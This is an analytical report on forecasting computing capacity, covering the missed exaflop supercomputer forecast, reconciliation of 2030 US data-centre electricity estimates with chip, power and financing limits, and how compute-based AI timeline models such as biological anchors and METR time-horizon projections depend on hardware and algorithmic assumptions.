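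In 2018 the fastest machine was Summit, also at Oak Ridge. Kogge and Dally calculate in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022) that Summit would have had to be 6.7 times larger to reach an exaflop, so the forecast for 2018 was 6.7 times too high. Spread over ten years, that is an error of 21% a year, more than twice the worst figure in the table of data-centre electricity forecasts. The four-year error in the date and the 6.7-fold error in the quantity are two measures of the same mistake.

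The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported that the official American target for an exaflop machine slipped from 2018 to 2020 and then to between 2023 and 2025. Frontier reached an exaflop before 2023, so the last revision was too pessimistic. The TOP500 list may also give too late a date for the first exaflop machine. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several exaflop-class machines that it never submitted. If one of them ran before June 2022, the original forecast was off by less than it seems.

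### Twenty megawatts

The power target came from a budget rule, which *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the machine's design, explains. A facility should not pay more for electricity over a machine's life than it paid for the machine. In 2008 a supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, and a megawatt cost about $1 million a year, so

power limit = $100 million ÷ (5 years × $1 million per MW-year) = 20 MW.

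| | Target or projection, 2008–2010 | Frontier, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per exaflop | target 20 MW; the 2008 designs needed 68–155 MW | 19 MW (21.1 MW in total) |
| Speed per watt | 50 gigaflops | 52 gigaflops |
| Cost | under $200 million | budget limit of $400–600 million |
| Parallel work | about a billion operations at once | 530 million threads, two operations each per cycle |
| Time between hardware failures | 24 minutes, or 4 hours with parts ten times as reliable | not much better than 4 hours |

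The power target, which looked unreachable in 2008, was the one that Frontier met almost exactly. Al Geist of Oak Ridge later recalled "serious concern" in 2009 that exaflop machines might not be possible. Kogge, who led the 2008 study, and Dally write that it missed, among other things, 500-watt chips that engineers could still cool and designs that combine ordinary processors with GPUs. The study's most ambitious design had 166 million simple cores, whereas Frontier does most of its work on 37,632 GPUs.

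Engineers in 2008 estimated quite accurately how much power an exaflop machine would need with the technology they knew. Their best design needed 67 MW, and Summit, scaled up 6.7 times to reach an exaflop, would also have drawn about 67 MW. A government could probably have had an exaflop machine in 2018 by paying around $67 million a year for power and several times Summit's purchase price, but nobody wanted to pay that much, so the date slipped.

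Frontier also fell short of the 2008 group's definition of exascale, a thousandfold gain in memory and data transfer as well as arithmetic. Memory per unit of speed has fallen more than tenfold since 2008. The US Department of Energy settled for a different goal, running scientific programs 50 times faster than on its machines of about 20 petaflops. The programs described in the paper *Frontier* beat that goal, with gains of 70 to 500 times over older machines, though some of the gain came from rewritten software.

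### Why growth slowed after 2013

Kogge and Dally date the slowdown in TOP500 performance growth to 2013, but its cause is older. For decades, each generation of smaller transistors ran at a lower voltage, so a chip could do more work on the same power. Voltage then stopped falling, and clock speeds have been essentially flat since 2008. Builders kept up the earlier growth rate for a few more years by making machines that drew far more power. Roadrunner drew about 2.3 MW and Tianhe-2 drew 17.8 MW, close to the limit the Americans had chosen.

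| Fastest machine | Speed | Power | Speed per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013, Roadrunner to Tianhe-2 | 33x | 7.6x | 4.3x |
| 2013–2022, Tianhe-2 to Frontier | 33x | 1.2x | 27x |

Chips improved slightly faster after 2013 than before, with speed per watt rising about 44% a year instead of 34%. The whole slowdown in these figures comes from power, which had been growing 1.5x a year and then almost stopped growing. Someone who had split the trend into speed per watt and power in 2013 would have seen that power growth was about to stall.

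Growth has since slowed further. LineShine, a Chinese machine built with domestic processors, took first place in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops, only twice Frontier's original score four years earlier. El Capitan, the American machine it displaced, achieves 60.9 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026). That is 17% better than Frontier in 2022 and implies a power draw of nearly 30 MW.

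The combined speed of all 500 machines rose from 14.99 exaflops in November 2025 to 18.74 in June 2026, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and to 19.57 in November 2026, according to Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). That is growth of 31% in a year, but only 16% without LineShine. The November 2026 list had just 27 new machines, the fewest ever. Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) links this to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. If he is right, AI demand is now slowing the growth of a list that people once used to forecast computing in general.

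### Forecasts of a zettaflop

A zettaflop is 10²¹ operations a second, or a thousand exaflops. Participants in a 2005 Workshop on the Frontiers of Extreme Computing were considering zettaflop machines three years before the first petaflop machine, Roadrunner. The first exaflop machine, Frontier, came 14 years after Roadrunner, and another 14 years would put the first zettaflop machine in 2036. Kogge and Dally consider that "not feasible" on the HPL test. They expect the energy for one 64-bit operation to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3, but a zettaflop machine would still need 2 to 3 GW, not counting the energy to move data. They think a thousandfold gain on real scientific problems might be possible through specialised chips and AI methods.

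As of late 2026, LineShine would have to be 455 times faster to reach a zettaflop. That would happen in 2035 if performance doubled every year, as it once did, in about 2042 at the 2013–2022 pace, and in the early 2060s at the pace since 2022. The list's growth since 2013 therefore doesn't support a forecast of a zettaflop in the 2030s. At El Capitan's efficiency, a zettaflop machine would also draw 16 GW.

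AI companies already have a zettascale computer if speed is measured in 8-bit arithmetic. Colossus 2, with 1.11 million H100e, has a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. So a forecast of "zettascale" that doesn't specify the number of bits could already be true, or could be a decade or more early.

### Why the list says little about AI

Companies seldom submit their AI clusters to the TOP500 list. The Next Platform (2025) notes that some owners run the list's benchmark test while setting up a machine but don't submit the result. For a company short of compute, a place on the list has little value, and the test takes time from paying work. At the rental prices used earlier, a day on 100,000 H100s is worth $3 million to $5 million. *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the test as a distraction for such owners.

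The 100,000 H100s that trained Grok 3 are not on the list, but the score of Eagle, a machine in Microsoft's cloud, allows a rough estimate of how they would have performed. Eagle, the only cloud company's machine in the top ten, scored 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s, or 39 teraflops per chip. At that rate, the Grok 3 chips would have scored about 3.9 exaflops, nearly 80% more than LineShine, more than a year before LineShine appeared. Открытые системы cites an Epoch AI estimate that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

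HPL also tests higher-precision arithmetic than most AI training uses. Most training uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, and chip designers have focused on those. A variant of the test, HPL-MxP, calculates mostly at lower precision and then corrects the answer. El Capitan scores 16.7 exaflops on it, nine times its HPL score, while LineShine isn't among the three fastest. Experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine's rank may reflect China's wish to look self-sufficient in computing more than its position in AI.

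### What carries over to AI compute

Hartree's mistake is easy to repeat, because most forecasts of AI use also start from present users at present prices.

The exaflop forecast shows that a trend line can fit almost perfectly five years into a ten-year forecast and then fail, which could also happen to the AI training trend. Splitting growth into its factors helps identify which of them has a limit. For supercomputers, that was power. If the power of AI clusters also stopped growing, compute would grow only as fast as chip efficiency, which EPRI estimates improves 33–52% a year. The performance of the fastest supercomputers grew 44% a year under that constraint, while the training trend is 4–5x a year.

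The 20 MW ceiling doesn't apply to AI sites. Servers and networking for an AI site cost about $26 million per megawatt, while five years of electricity at the laboratories' old price would cost about $5 million per megawatt. The 2008 rule would therefore allow an AI developer several times the power its chips can use. Colossus 2 has about 45 times the power that Frontier drew. AI developers are limited by how soon they can get a grid connection and how much investors will lend them, and both limits are easier to change than a government laboratory's budget.

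AI clusters have also gained performance by using arithmetic with fewer bits, which the TOP500 list excludes by design. Developers can't halve the number of bits many more times, which matters for any forecast that extends a trend including this gain. The list has used 64-bit arithmetic since 1993. This makes it nearly useless for measuring AI, but the fixed standard also made it possible to measure the error in the exaflop forecast to within a few months. Nobody can yet do that for a forecast of AI training compute.

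## Reconciling the estimates and stating the uncertainty

Forecasts for US data centres in 2030 include 90 GW from the utilities, 118 GW from BloombergNEF, 148 GW from Berkeley Lab and more than 180 GW from S&P Global. Walton reports a spread of about 100 GW among outside forecasts of installed capacity that year. Most of these figures measure different things, so a reader choosing between them should convert them to the same year, region, unit and scope before asking what the forecasters disagree about.

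### Converting to a common basis

The utilities' 90 GW is only the growth in peak load after 2025, while Berkeley Lab's 148 GW is the capacity of grid connections, of which sites use about half. Walton calls the 118 GW demand, but BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) calls it installed capacity. BloombergNEF's 207 GW for 2033 comes from a separate scenario based on chip sales, so it is not a continuation of the 118 GW projection.

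Annual electricity use is a convenient basis for comparing the estimates. Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF expects data centres to use around 12% of US electricity in 2030. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is 11.8% of a national total that assumes all other electricity use will be 24% higher than in 2024. BloombergNEF's 12% would be about 660 TWh of that total, or about 530 TWh if other use stayed flat. In both cases, the 118 GW and the 148 GW correspond to similar amounts of electricity.

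The utilities' figure of 90 GW covers only growth, so existing demand has to be added before comparing it with the other estimates. Existing data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, which at a load factor of 81% (average draw over peak draw) is a peak of 33 GW. Adding the 90 GW gives 123 GW, or about 870 TWh a year at the same load factor. This makes the utilities' estimate one of the largest, although its headline figure is the smallest.

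| Forecast for 2030 | As published | Conversion | TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, early 2025 | 430 TWh | none | 430 |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | 118 GW installed | 12% of US electricity | 530–660 |
| EPRI, 2026 | 380–790 TWh | none | 380–790 |
| Berkeley Lab, June 2026 | 148 GW of connections | 50% average use | 649 |
| Utilities, 2025 | 90 GW of growth | add 33 GW, 81% load factor | 870 |
| S&P Global, 2026 | over 180 GW | same use of capacity as BloombergNEF | over 800–1,000 |

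Differences in scope are harder to correct than differences in units. EPRI counts cryptocurrency mining and Berkeley Lab doesn't. US mining used about 70 TWh in 2023, and subtracting that from EPRI's 2024 estimate would leave 107 to 122 TWh, against Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for the same year. EPRI must count either much less mining than that or far fewer ordinary data centres than Berkeley Lab. Until someone establishes which, subtracting mining is as likely to add an error as to remove one. Other differences in scope can be much larger. Koomey (2026), in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, estimates that all computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, roughly four times the share of data centres alone.

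Much of the remaining difference between the estimates comes from when they were made. BloombergNEF raised its 2030 forecast by 52% between December 2025 and July 2026. Undoing that revision gives 350 to 430 TWh, close to the IEA's early-2025 figure. BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast has risen even more. Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?* (2025) reports that the December forecast was 106 GW, up 36% from April 2025, which implies 78 GW in April. The July 2026 forecast is 194 GW.

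Forecasts made in 2026 therefore mostly put the central figure between about 530 and 660 TWh, and the fourfold spread in gigawatt figures largely disappears. S&P Global's forecast is still well above the others, perhaps because S&P counts contracted rather than working capacity or expects more construction.

### The share of the world's chips

The next step is to test the estimates against physical and financial limits. A regional forecast implies a share of the world's accelerators:

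share = (growth in load ÷ power per chip) ÷ chips made worldwide.

In *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), London Economics International applied this test to forecasts by US utilities and grid operators. (This Boston consultancy is not the London Economics that worked on the British survey.) It added up forecasts covering 77% of the US power sector, using the low case where there was one, and got 57 GW of data-centre growth from 2025 to 2030. It assumed that each chip, with its share of other equipment and cooling, draws about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030, so the growth would need about 35 million chips. It expected the world to make 39 million in those years, so American data centres would have to take 90% of them. It concluded that the forecasts could not all come true, since the United States had less than half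 of the market.

The method is sound, but the estimate of chip supply was much too low. London Economics International started from 3.85 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 and applied growth rates for the semiconductor industry as a whole, which averaged 10.7% a year and gave 7.9 million chips in 2030. Berkeley Lab's data show just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024 alone, and 19 million forecast for 2030. Steady growth between those two figures gives 78 million chips from 2025 to 2030, which halves the American share to 45%. (The study's client was the Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental advocacy group, but the low supply figure came from ordinary industry forecasts.)

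The American share of the market also looks higher now. London Economics International relied partly on Nvidia's sales by country, which record where Nvidia bills its customers, not where the chips end up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. BloombergNEF expects the United States to have 64% of the world's AI chips in 2033, measured by power.

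Chips differ so much that it's better to repeat the test in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads. Roughly 15 GW of that was sold in 2025, judging by the computing power sold that year and the power draw of current racks. If the utilities' 90 GW of growth is all AI, and the 22 GW of older chips in the United States also need replacing by 2030, the world would have to ship 155 to 175 GW of chips in five years, assuming an American share of 64% to 72%. Shipments measured in power would need to grow 25% to 30% a year from 2025.

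They have been growing much faster than that. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and if efficiency improves by 33% to 52% a year, the power of the chips sold grows by 64% to 88%. So the utilities' forecast, which seemed to fail the chip test in July 2025, now passes it easily. The calculation ignores that some of the forecast growth isn't from AI, which reduces the number of chips needed, and that chips seldom all run at full power at once, which increases it.

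### Power connections

BloombergNEF now treats chip supply as the upper bound on data-centre growth and electricity as the constraint. In its chip scenario, the world adds up to 325 GW of data-centre capacity between 2023 and 2033 if nothing else limits growth, with 207 GW in the United States. The scenario exceeds its main forecast by 42 GW in 2030 and 63 GW in 2033. The gap could close if companies replace chips sooner, install more abroad or buy fewer, or if builders work at an unprecedented rate.

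BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of data-centre demand in one year. Installed capacity was just over 47 GW at the end of 2025, so reaching 118 GW in 2030 would require adding 14 GW a year. The utilities' forecast would require 18 GW a year, and S&P Global's at least 27 GW. On-site gas plants can fill part of the gap. Developers have announced 124 GW of them, although BloombergNEF could find a planned opening date for only 56% of that capacity. This test casts more doubt on the high forecasts than the chip test does, but 10 GW is only the record so far, and utilities are trying to exceed it.

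### Money

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending as of late October, by Bloomberg's count (The Next Web, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune (2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*), and Anthropic's was approaching $45 billion in May, according to Epoch AI. The commitments are therefore more than thirty times the two companies' combined annualised revenue.

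That ratio is a poor test because the $3 trillion includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Spread evenly over ten years, it's $300 billion a year, about three times the two companies' revenue. The five companies can also pay from their advertising, cloud and other businesses, though the buildout has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

A more useful question is how much capacity a given level of spending buys. Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. We assume that 68% of it goes to the United States, the midpoint of the two estimates above, and that a gigawatt of IT load costs $38 billion.

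| Yearly change in spending after 2026 | World total, 2026–2030 | US IT load it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| +70% | $18.9 trillion | 337 GW |
| +20% | $7.4 trillion | 133 GW |
| none | $5.0 trillion | 89 GW |
| −20% | $3.4 trillion | 60 GW |

The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If all AI spending grew at that rate until 2030, it would reach about 8% of today's world output, so a forecast that depends on that growth continuing fails the test. Flat spending would cover the roughly 71 GW of new capacity in BloombergNEF's main forecast, with some left over to replace old chips.

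Customers also have to pay for the capacity once it exists. BloombergNEF expects AI to use about half of US capacity. Renting half of the 71 GW at $14 per watt per year would cost roughly $500 billion a year. If AI companies spend half their revenue on compute, they would need $1 trillion a year, about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic take in now. Their revenue would have to grow 80% a year for four years. This is conceivable, since Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, but OpenAI's was roughly unchanged over the two months to the end of November. Advertising and cloud businesses will pay for part of the capacity, so AI companies would need less revenue than this. Even so, revenue looks like a tighter limit on 2030 capacity than chip production.

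### What the fall in AI shares could change

Investors lowered their expectations in the autumn of 2026. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the worst day partly to doubts about financing and about returns on AI spending.

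A lower share price makes a company's next chip order harder to finance, though it doesn't cancel existing orders. This matters most for companies that depend on outside money. BloombergNEF found that first-time builders had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, with a combined 87 GW. The biggest reason it raised its forecast in July was that announced projects had grown by 101 GW since December. A forecast that rises with announcements will also fall when developers withdraw them, and a planner who adopted the July figure would then have to lower it.

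In the spending table, if companies cut spending 20% a year instead of raising it 20% a year as planned, the capacity they could buy by 2030 would fall from 133 to 60 GW. Nearly all of that fall would come after 2027, because companies have already ordered the chips and started the buildings for the next year or so. The autumn's losses are therefore a good reason to widen the range for 2030, but they give little reason to change a forecast for 2027.

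### Combining uncertain factors

Most compute forecasts multiply several uncertain factors, so their errors multiply too. The easiest way to combine them is to take logarithms, which turns the product into a sum. If factor i has a one-standard-deviation error of f_i (1.5 means that the truth is probably within 1.5 times the estimate in either direction), let σ_i = ln f_i. Then

σ² = Σ σ_i² + 2 Σ ρ_ij σ_i σ_j,

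where ρ_ij is the correlation between the errors in factors i and j, and the second sum covers each pair once. The combined error factor is e^σ. For five factors that each have an error of 1.5x, the result depends heavily on the correlation.

| Correlation between every pair | Combined error |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2.5x |
| 0.2 | 3.4x |
| 0.5 | 4.8x |
| 1 (fully correlated) | 7.6x |

Forecasters often assume the factors in an estimate are independent because it's simple, but several factors usually have a common cause. For inference, better AI models would raise the number of users, the requests per user and the tokens per request together. Correlations can also be negative. Market analysts halved their forecast of accelerator units for 2030 while expecting each unit to be more powerful, so errors in the two factors partly cancel. If two factors are each uncertain by 1.5x and have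 a correlation of −0.5, their product is uncertain by 1.5x, compared with 1.8x if they are independent.

One large uncertainty usually dominates the combined error. If one factor has an error of 3x and four others have errors of 1.2x, the combined error is 3.2x. Measuring the four small factors perfectly would only reduce it to 3x, so a forecaster should focus on the large one.

It also matters whether a source's range is a 90% interval or one standard deviation. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales are mostly about 1.5x in either direction, which is 1.28x at one standard deviation. Multiplying five independent factors with that uncertainty would give a combined uncertainty of 1.7x at one standard deviation. Treating the 1.5x as one standard deviation would incorrectly give 2.5x.

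### Stacked extremes and scenarios without probabilities

A common way to produce a range is to set every input to its high value, then every input to its low value. For the five 1.5x factors above, the high values together give 7.6 times the central estimate. The chance of a result that high is about 1 in 80 if the factors are independent and about 1 in 6 if they are fully correlated, so a reader can't tell from the range alone how likely its endpoints are.

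Berkeley Lab's outer range of 521 to 843 TWh comes from stacking the extremes of the inputs in this way. Smith and colleagues say that the inputs are unlikely to all reach their extremes together. But the range leaves out higher GPU sales, so the true figure could exceed 843 TWh more easily than the stacking suggests.

Scenarios without probabilities have a similar problem. Blanford and colleagues give EPRI's range of 380 to 790 TWh without saying how likely the outcome is to fall inside it. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 548 TWh, then an 80% chance of falling inside the range implies about a 2% chance of exceeding 1,000 TWh. A 50% chance of falling inside it implies a 13% chance. A utility deciding whether to build a spare power station would act differently on those two numbers.

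Forecasters sometimes leave out probabilities because they have no way to calculate them. This is a fair reason not to claim precision, but every planner who uses the scenarios then has to guess the probabilities, knowing less than the forecaster does. A rough judgement such as "about three chances in four" is more useful than none, and people can later check how accurate such judgements were.

### Comparing ranges with past errors

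Past forecast errors give an independent check on how wide a range should be. The two older shipment-based forecasts of US data-centre electricity were off on growth by 6% to 9% a year, which compounds to between 1.3x and 1.5x over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Applying the larger error to 649 TWh gives a range of about 420 to 1,000 TWh, twice as wide as Berkeley Lab's stress test. EPRI's range, about 1.4x either side of its middle, fits the past errors better than the stress test does.

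Recent revisions suggest that even 1.5x isn't too cautious. BloombergNEF changed its 2030 forecast by that much in seven months, and installed capacity in 2025 was 16% higher than it had forecast. Its 2035 forecast rose in both of the last two editions, first by 36% and then by 83%. An efficient forecaster's revisions should be as likely to go down as up, so two large increases in a row weakly suggest that BloombergNEF was slow to take in new evidence.

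With a central estimate of 600 TWh and a one-standard-deviation error of 1.5x, the 80% range would be about 360 to 1,000 TWh. The ceilings justify a narrower range. At the ratios used above, 1,000 TWh would require 180 to 220 GW of capacity, and so at least 26 GW of additions every year, when the record is 10 GW. Use of 360 TWh would mean growth of only 9% a year from 2025, which is hard to believe with so much already under construction. A reasonable forecast is therefore that US data centres, excluding cryptocurrency mining, will use about 600 TWh in 2030, with an 80% chance of between 400 and 900 TWh, based on evidence up to November 2026. This forecast is partly a judgement, but it can be scored in 2031 because it specifies the quantity, year, scope and date of the evidence.

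### Indicators to watch

Chip orders give the earliest firm evidence of demand, up to two years ahead, but a single quarter can mislead. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by 65%. The extra million H100-equivalents were about a tenth of what the world probably bought that quarter. A forecaster should wait for several quarters above or below trend, and convert the orders to electrical power, before changing an electricity forecast.

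Construction starts give firmer evidence about a particular region. BloombergNEF finds that projects have historically become less risky once construction begins. Its figures imply that construction takes 2.3 to 2.7 years, so a site that has not broken ground by mid-2028 is unlikely to be running at the end of 2030. Requests and announcements deserve much less weight. S&P Global reports that the utility group AEP had commitments for 24 GW of new demand by 2030, compared with 190 GW of requests.

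Rental prices show whether supply or demand is limiting compute use. Because chips deliver about 30% more compute per dollar each year, the price of an H100e-hour should fall about 23% a year when supply and demand grow in step. The 30% rise in GPU rental prices in 2026 was therefore a stronger sign of shortage than it looks. While prices stay above that falling path, served demand equals what suppliers can install, and chip and construction forecasts are the better guide. If prices fall well below it, demand has become the limit, and the model based on users and tokens is the better guide.

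Token counts need the most correction. Li's figures imply that each unit of 8-bit compute could serve about 1.8 times as much agentic work after a year. If the mix of models stayed the same, tenfold growth in tokens would then need at most 5.6 times the compute. Token revenue is a better indicator of compute demand than token count, because cheap models can multiply the count without using many chips.

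| Indicator | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if | Approximate effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | ordered power beats the forecast for several quarters | buyers cancel or postpone | 15% more or fewer accelerators moves 2030 electricity by about 11% |
| Construction starts | more capacity breaks ground than the forecast needs | starts fall behind | each extra GW adds 4.5–5.6 TWh a year |
| Rental price per H100e-hour | it falls less than 23% a year | it falls much faster | changes which method to trust |
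| Revenue from tokens | it grows faster than 80% a year | it stalls for several quarters | each $10 billion a year pays for about 0.4 GW |

An indicator should move the estimate only part of the way. If the old estimate has a log error of σ_0 and the new evidence σ_1, the weight on the new evidence is

w = σ_0² ÷ (σ_0² + σ_1²).

Suppose the old estimate is 600 TWh with an error of 1.4x, and a year of strong chip orders points to 900 TWh with an error of 1.6x. The chip orders get a weight of 0.34, so the new estimate is 600 × 1.5^0.34, or about 690 TWh. If data on construction starts also point to 900 TWh, the estimate should rise by less than the formula gives, because developers start buildings to house the chips they have ordered.

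## Using compute forecasts to estimate AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability, and many of the best-known ones start from compute. Forecasters estimate how much training compute the capability would take, then project when developers will have that much. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so forecasters multiply the FLOP of a training run by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year and call the product effective compute.

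### Four models and their compute assumptions

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates how many FLOP it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. TAI means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra used biology to get a range. A human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She put most of the weight on estimates in between, for neural networks about the size of a brain.

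In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that budgets would then double every two years. Compute cost a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that price to halve about every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every two to three years. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

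Cotra's compute forecast was very good. It implies a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and that year's largest known run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. But her assumed rate of algorithmic progress was much too slow. Her halving times imply that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates a factor of about six.

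Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, near the middle of Cotra's range. If algorithmic progress halves it every 2.5 years, effective compute grows 2.5x a year and reaches the requirement in about 2042. If algorithms instead improve sixfold a year, the estimated rate since 2020, and everything else stays the same, the date is 2028. That estimate comes from benchmarks of today's models and may not carry over to systems as large as her anchors, so 2028 is no better as a forecast. But changing the assumed rate of algorithmic progress moved the date by 14 years, and no count of chips could have corrected that assumption.

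Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) adds a feedback loop. As AI takes over more research tasks, algorithms and chips improve faster, which produces better AI. Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to go from AI that could do 20% of the economy's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He guessed that the second system would need about 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. If compute grows 2.6x and algorithms improve 6x each year, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in 3.4 years even without the feedback loop.

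Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model calculates investment from the choices of simulated investors, who weigh spending now against income from automating work later and divide compute between training new models and running existing ones. With the default settings, the returns are so large that investing trillions of dollars a year pays off almost at once. Actual spending is approaching $1 trillion in 2026. GATE is better for estimating the investment that automation could justify than for predicting how much lenders will finance.

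Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, is the easiest to check. Dean estimated the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and expected it to grow 2.25x a year, to 100 million by December 2027. He expected the leading developer's share to reach 15–20% by then.

| Assumption | What has happened |
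|---|---|
| Cotra: largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Cotra: algorithms improve 1.3–1.4x a year | about 6x, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| GATE: trillions of dollars a year almost at once | approaching $1 trillion in 2026 |
| *AI 2027*: about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025 | 17 to 20 million |
| *AI 2027*: world stock grows 2.25x a year | about 3x in 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: leading developer has 15–20% by the end of 2027 | 10–15% at the end of 2025 |

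If the stock keeps growing about threefold a year, it will pass 100 million around the middle of 2027, half a year earlier than Dean forecast. So hardware forecasts have been accurate or a little low, and the largest known error concerns algorithms.

### From compute growth to time horizon

These models depend on a guess about how much compute a distant capability needs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) avoids that guess by using a capability that researchers already measure, an AI model's time horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that the AI model completes with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, the horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

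Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute, E the compute for experiments, and A the efficiency of the algorithms. The horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, so

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by one percent. Growth here is logarithmic, which means that going from 4x a year to 2x a year halves it.

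Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments. More experiments speed up progress, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues write this as

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β.

If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E, where the two effects cancel. Compute has been growing so fast that this adjustment takes only months.

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of R&D compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting both into the first equation gives

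growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and an earlier study of OpenAI estimates λ/β at about 0.95, so the multiplier is 0.89. If R&D compute grows 4x a year, the horizon grows 3.4x a year and doubles every 6.8 months. If compute grows 2x a year, the horizon doubles half as often, every 13.6 months.

The result requires γ to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it has, because compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ had fallen, one of those rates would have changed, unless something else offset the fall.

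### Tests on two model families

If γ is constant, models trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon and compute are both plotted on log scales. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

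A single slope for all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly in part because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which left the biggest with too little data for its size. Adjusting for this raised the share explained by the single slope to 95%.

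This is fair support for a constant γ across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but weaker support for the whole theory, because the test doesn't examine how experiments produce better algorithms. Some flattening remained after the adjustment, and a curve that lets γ decline fits slightly better, at 97%. If γ is declining, a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress more than the main model implies.

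### One-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029, as the past trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

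Longer tasks and higher reliability suffer longer delays because models reach them later, after more time at the slower pace. If a milestone lies T years away on the old trend, and after t years growth falls to a fraction s of its old rate, the delay is

(T − t) × (1/s − 1).

Suppose the old trend reaches one-month tasks at the end of 2029 and the slowdown starts at the beginning of 2028. For a four-year delay, the horizon's exponential growth rate must then fall to about a third of its old value, which means growing 1.5x a year instead of 3.3x. With a declining γ, even one-week tasks arrive seven years late, compared with two years late in the main model.

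Such a forecast may be difficult to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update on the subject, finds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Testing models on month-long tasks requires someone to build those tasks first.

### Is spending slowing down?

The latest figures show no slowdown in compute growth yet. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. Since a dollar buys about 30% more compute each year, this means their compute is growing roughly 5x and 4x a year. Anthropic's growth has also sped up recently. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly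 $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

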